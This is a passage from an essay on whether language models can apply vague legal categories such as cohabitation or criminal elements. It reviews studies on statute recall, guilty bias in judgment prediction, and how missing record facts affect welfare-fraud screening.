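Some rules are easy to write down, such as a savings limit of €16,000. Others use terms like "living together", and Denmark's guidelines on cohabitation explicitly leave the boundary open. To help interpret vague terms, *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) collects passages from past judgments in which judges explain why a term did or did not apply.

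Court cases are also examples, and they are not a representative sample, because courts see only the arrangements that somebody noticed and disputed. But a judgment, unlike a label, includes reasons, so a few explained cases can specify a legal category better than many labeled ones. If a judge explains that two people can be living together even though they have separate bedrooms, that settles the point for every similar household, even if investigators rarely visit such households.

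Who writes the definition also matters. *JUREX-4E* (2025) compared how legal experts and a language model given the statutes described the elements of six complicated Chinese crimes. The experts' descriptions scored higher on all four criteria, including precision and completeness. An agency that lets a model write the definition as well as apply it could therefore start from the wrong category.

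#### Whether the model knows the words

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this premise. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 82.5% on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that general-purpose models did well overall on two tests of Chinese statutory law but could be weaker on tasks that needed precise legal knowledge. *CLaw* (2025) compared ten models and found that those that recalled statutes better also tended to reason better about cases. One of them, Doubao-1.5-Pro, recalled statutes well but had trouble finding the right ones for a case.

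Labeled examples can still help. *PROSLEX* (2026) tested how well models identify which sections of the Indian Penal Code apply to a case. When the task was only to name the section, a smaller model trained on labeled cases did best, ahead of large models given no examples. GPT-4 did best when the task also required an explanation. Many of the models in these tests are now much weaker than the strongest ones, so their errors are a poor guide to those of current systems.

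A designer can combine the two approaches. In *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025), a classifier trained on past cases proposes several articles of law, and a language model breaks each into its elements and checks them against the facts. This narrows the language model's task, but bias in the past cases can still affect which articles the classifier proposes, and the language model won't check the right article if the classifier leaves it out.

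#### Whether the model decides by the elements

Knowing a definition does not guarantee using it, as the educated adults who classified 798 as odd show. The most informative test on criminal law is in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), where models had to decide whether defendants were guilty from the descriptions of the facts in court judgments. These descriptions mostly follow the prosecution's account, even when the court acquitted.

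The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on Chinese criminal cases. The innocent cases were rewritten versions of real ones. "Elements" means the model first sorted the facts into the person who acted, the victim or target, the conduct and the state of mind. "Three steps" means it then checked in turn whether the conduct met the definition of the crime, whether anything justified it, and whether the person was responsible.

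| Method | Innocent found guilty | Guilty found innocent | Average of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain question | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Elements | 56% | 22% | 39% |
| Elements and three steps | 53% | 4% | 29% |
| The same, with a defense lawyer | 11% | 34% | 22% |

Working through the elements made the model more accurate overall but, as Jeong and Lee stress, also led it to convict more innocent people. When asked the plain question, the model did no better than chance, and it convicted fewer innocent people only because it acquitted most defendants. Working through the elements did not make the model less likely to accept a one-sided account.

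The last row adds a second copy of the model, instructed to argue for the defense at every step. This greatly reduced wrongful convictions but increased wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee describe this defense lawyer as a counterweight that moves the boundary between guilty and not guilty, so the improvement is partly due to the model requiring more proof to convict.

They also collected 3,412 real South Korean judgments. Given the elements and three steps, Qwen convicted 84% of innocent defendants in these cases, and adding the lawyer reduced this to 17%. The lawyer was less effective with some other models, lowering GPT-4.1-mini's rate only from 60% to 58% and raising Llama-3.1-8B's from 37% to 46%.

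A model trained on examples can learn their incidental features instead of the legal definition. For comparison, Jeong and Lee tested a model that its developers had trained on the rewritten Chinese cases. It convicted only 9% of innocent defendants in those cases, but 83% in the Korean judgments. Jeong and Lee conclude that it had learned signs of innocence introduced by the rewriting, though the change of country may also have contributed.

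They attribute the bias to the legal text that language models learn from. Much of it consists of judgments, and courts rarely write judgments about people whom nobody suspected. A model may therefore compare a case with a typical offender, even if the agency gives it a written definition and no examples. An agency can test for this with pairs of records that differ in how typical the case looks but not in any element of the legal definition.

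Evaluating the model also requires correct answers to compare it with, and these are scarce. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats the evaluation of language models as itself a positive-unlabeled (PU) problem, because people check only a few of a model's judgments.

#### Whether the record contains the facts

Reading a rule perfectly doesn't help if the deciding fact is missing. *JusticeAxis* (2026) describes a system that handles this sensibly by assigning a separate agent to each element of an offence. Each element is either found, with the evidence for it, or unestablished. The system applies the law only after the agents have dealt with every element.

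Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's test instead counted a text as non-compliant if the model answered that it had too little information. They call this the conservative choice for a compliance tool, and it is reasonable if a person then reads the text. But if an agency treated the result as a finding, missing information would count as a violation. People with unusual lives may well have more information missing from their records, because standard forms have no place for their circumstances.

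In the invented benefit, the file shows that 12,000 claimants share finances with another adult, but not whether that adult is a partner. A model that applied the rule correctly would mark partnership as unestablished for all 12,000, including the 3,600 violators. It could then list the evidence that would settle the question, such as a tenancy agreement or an interview. A classifier trained to output only a score can't do this.

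But the agency can investigate only 4,000 claimants, so it still has to choose. If it asks the model how likely each claimant is to have a partner, it is again asking for Pr(y = 1 | x). Neither the rule nor the agency's file determines that probability, so the model would have to rely on whatever its training data contained about people who share finances or live in unusual households. Only a random audit would show whether its estimates were right.
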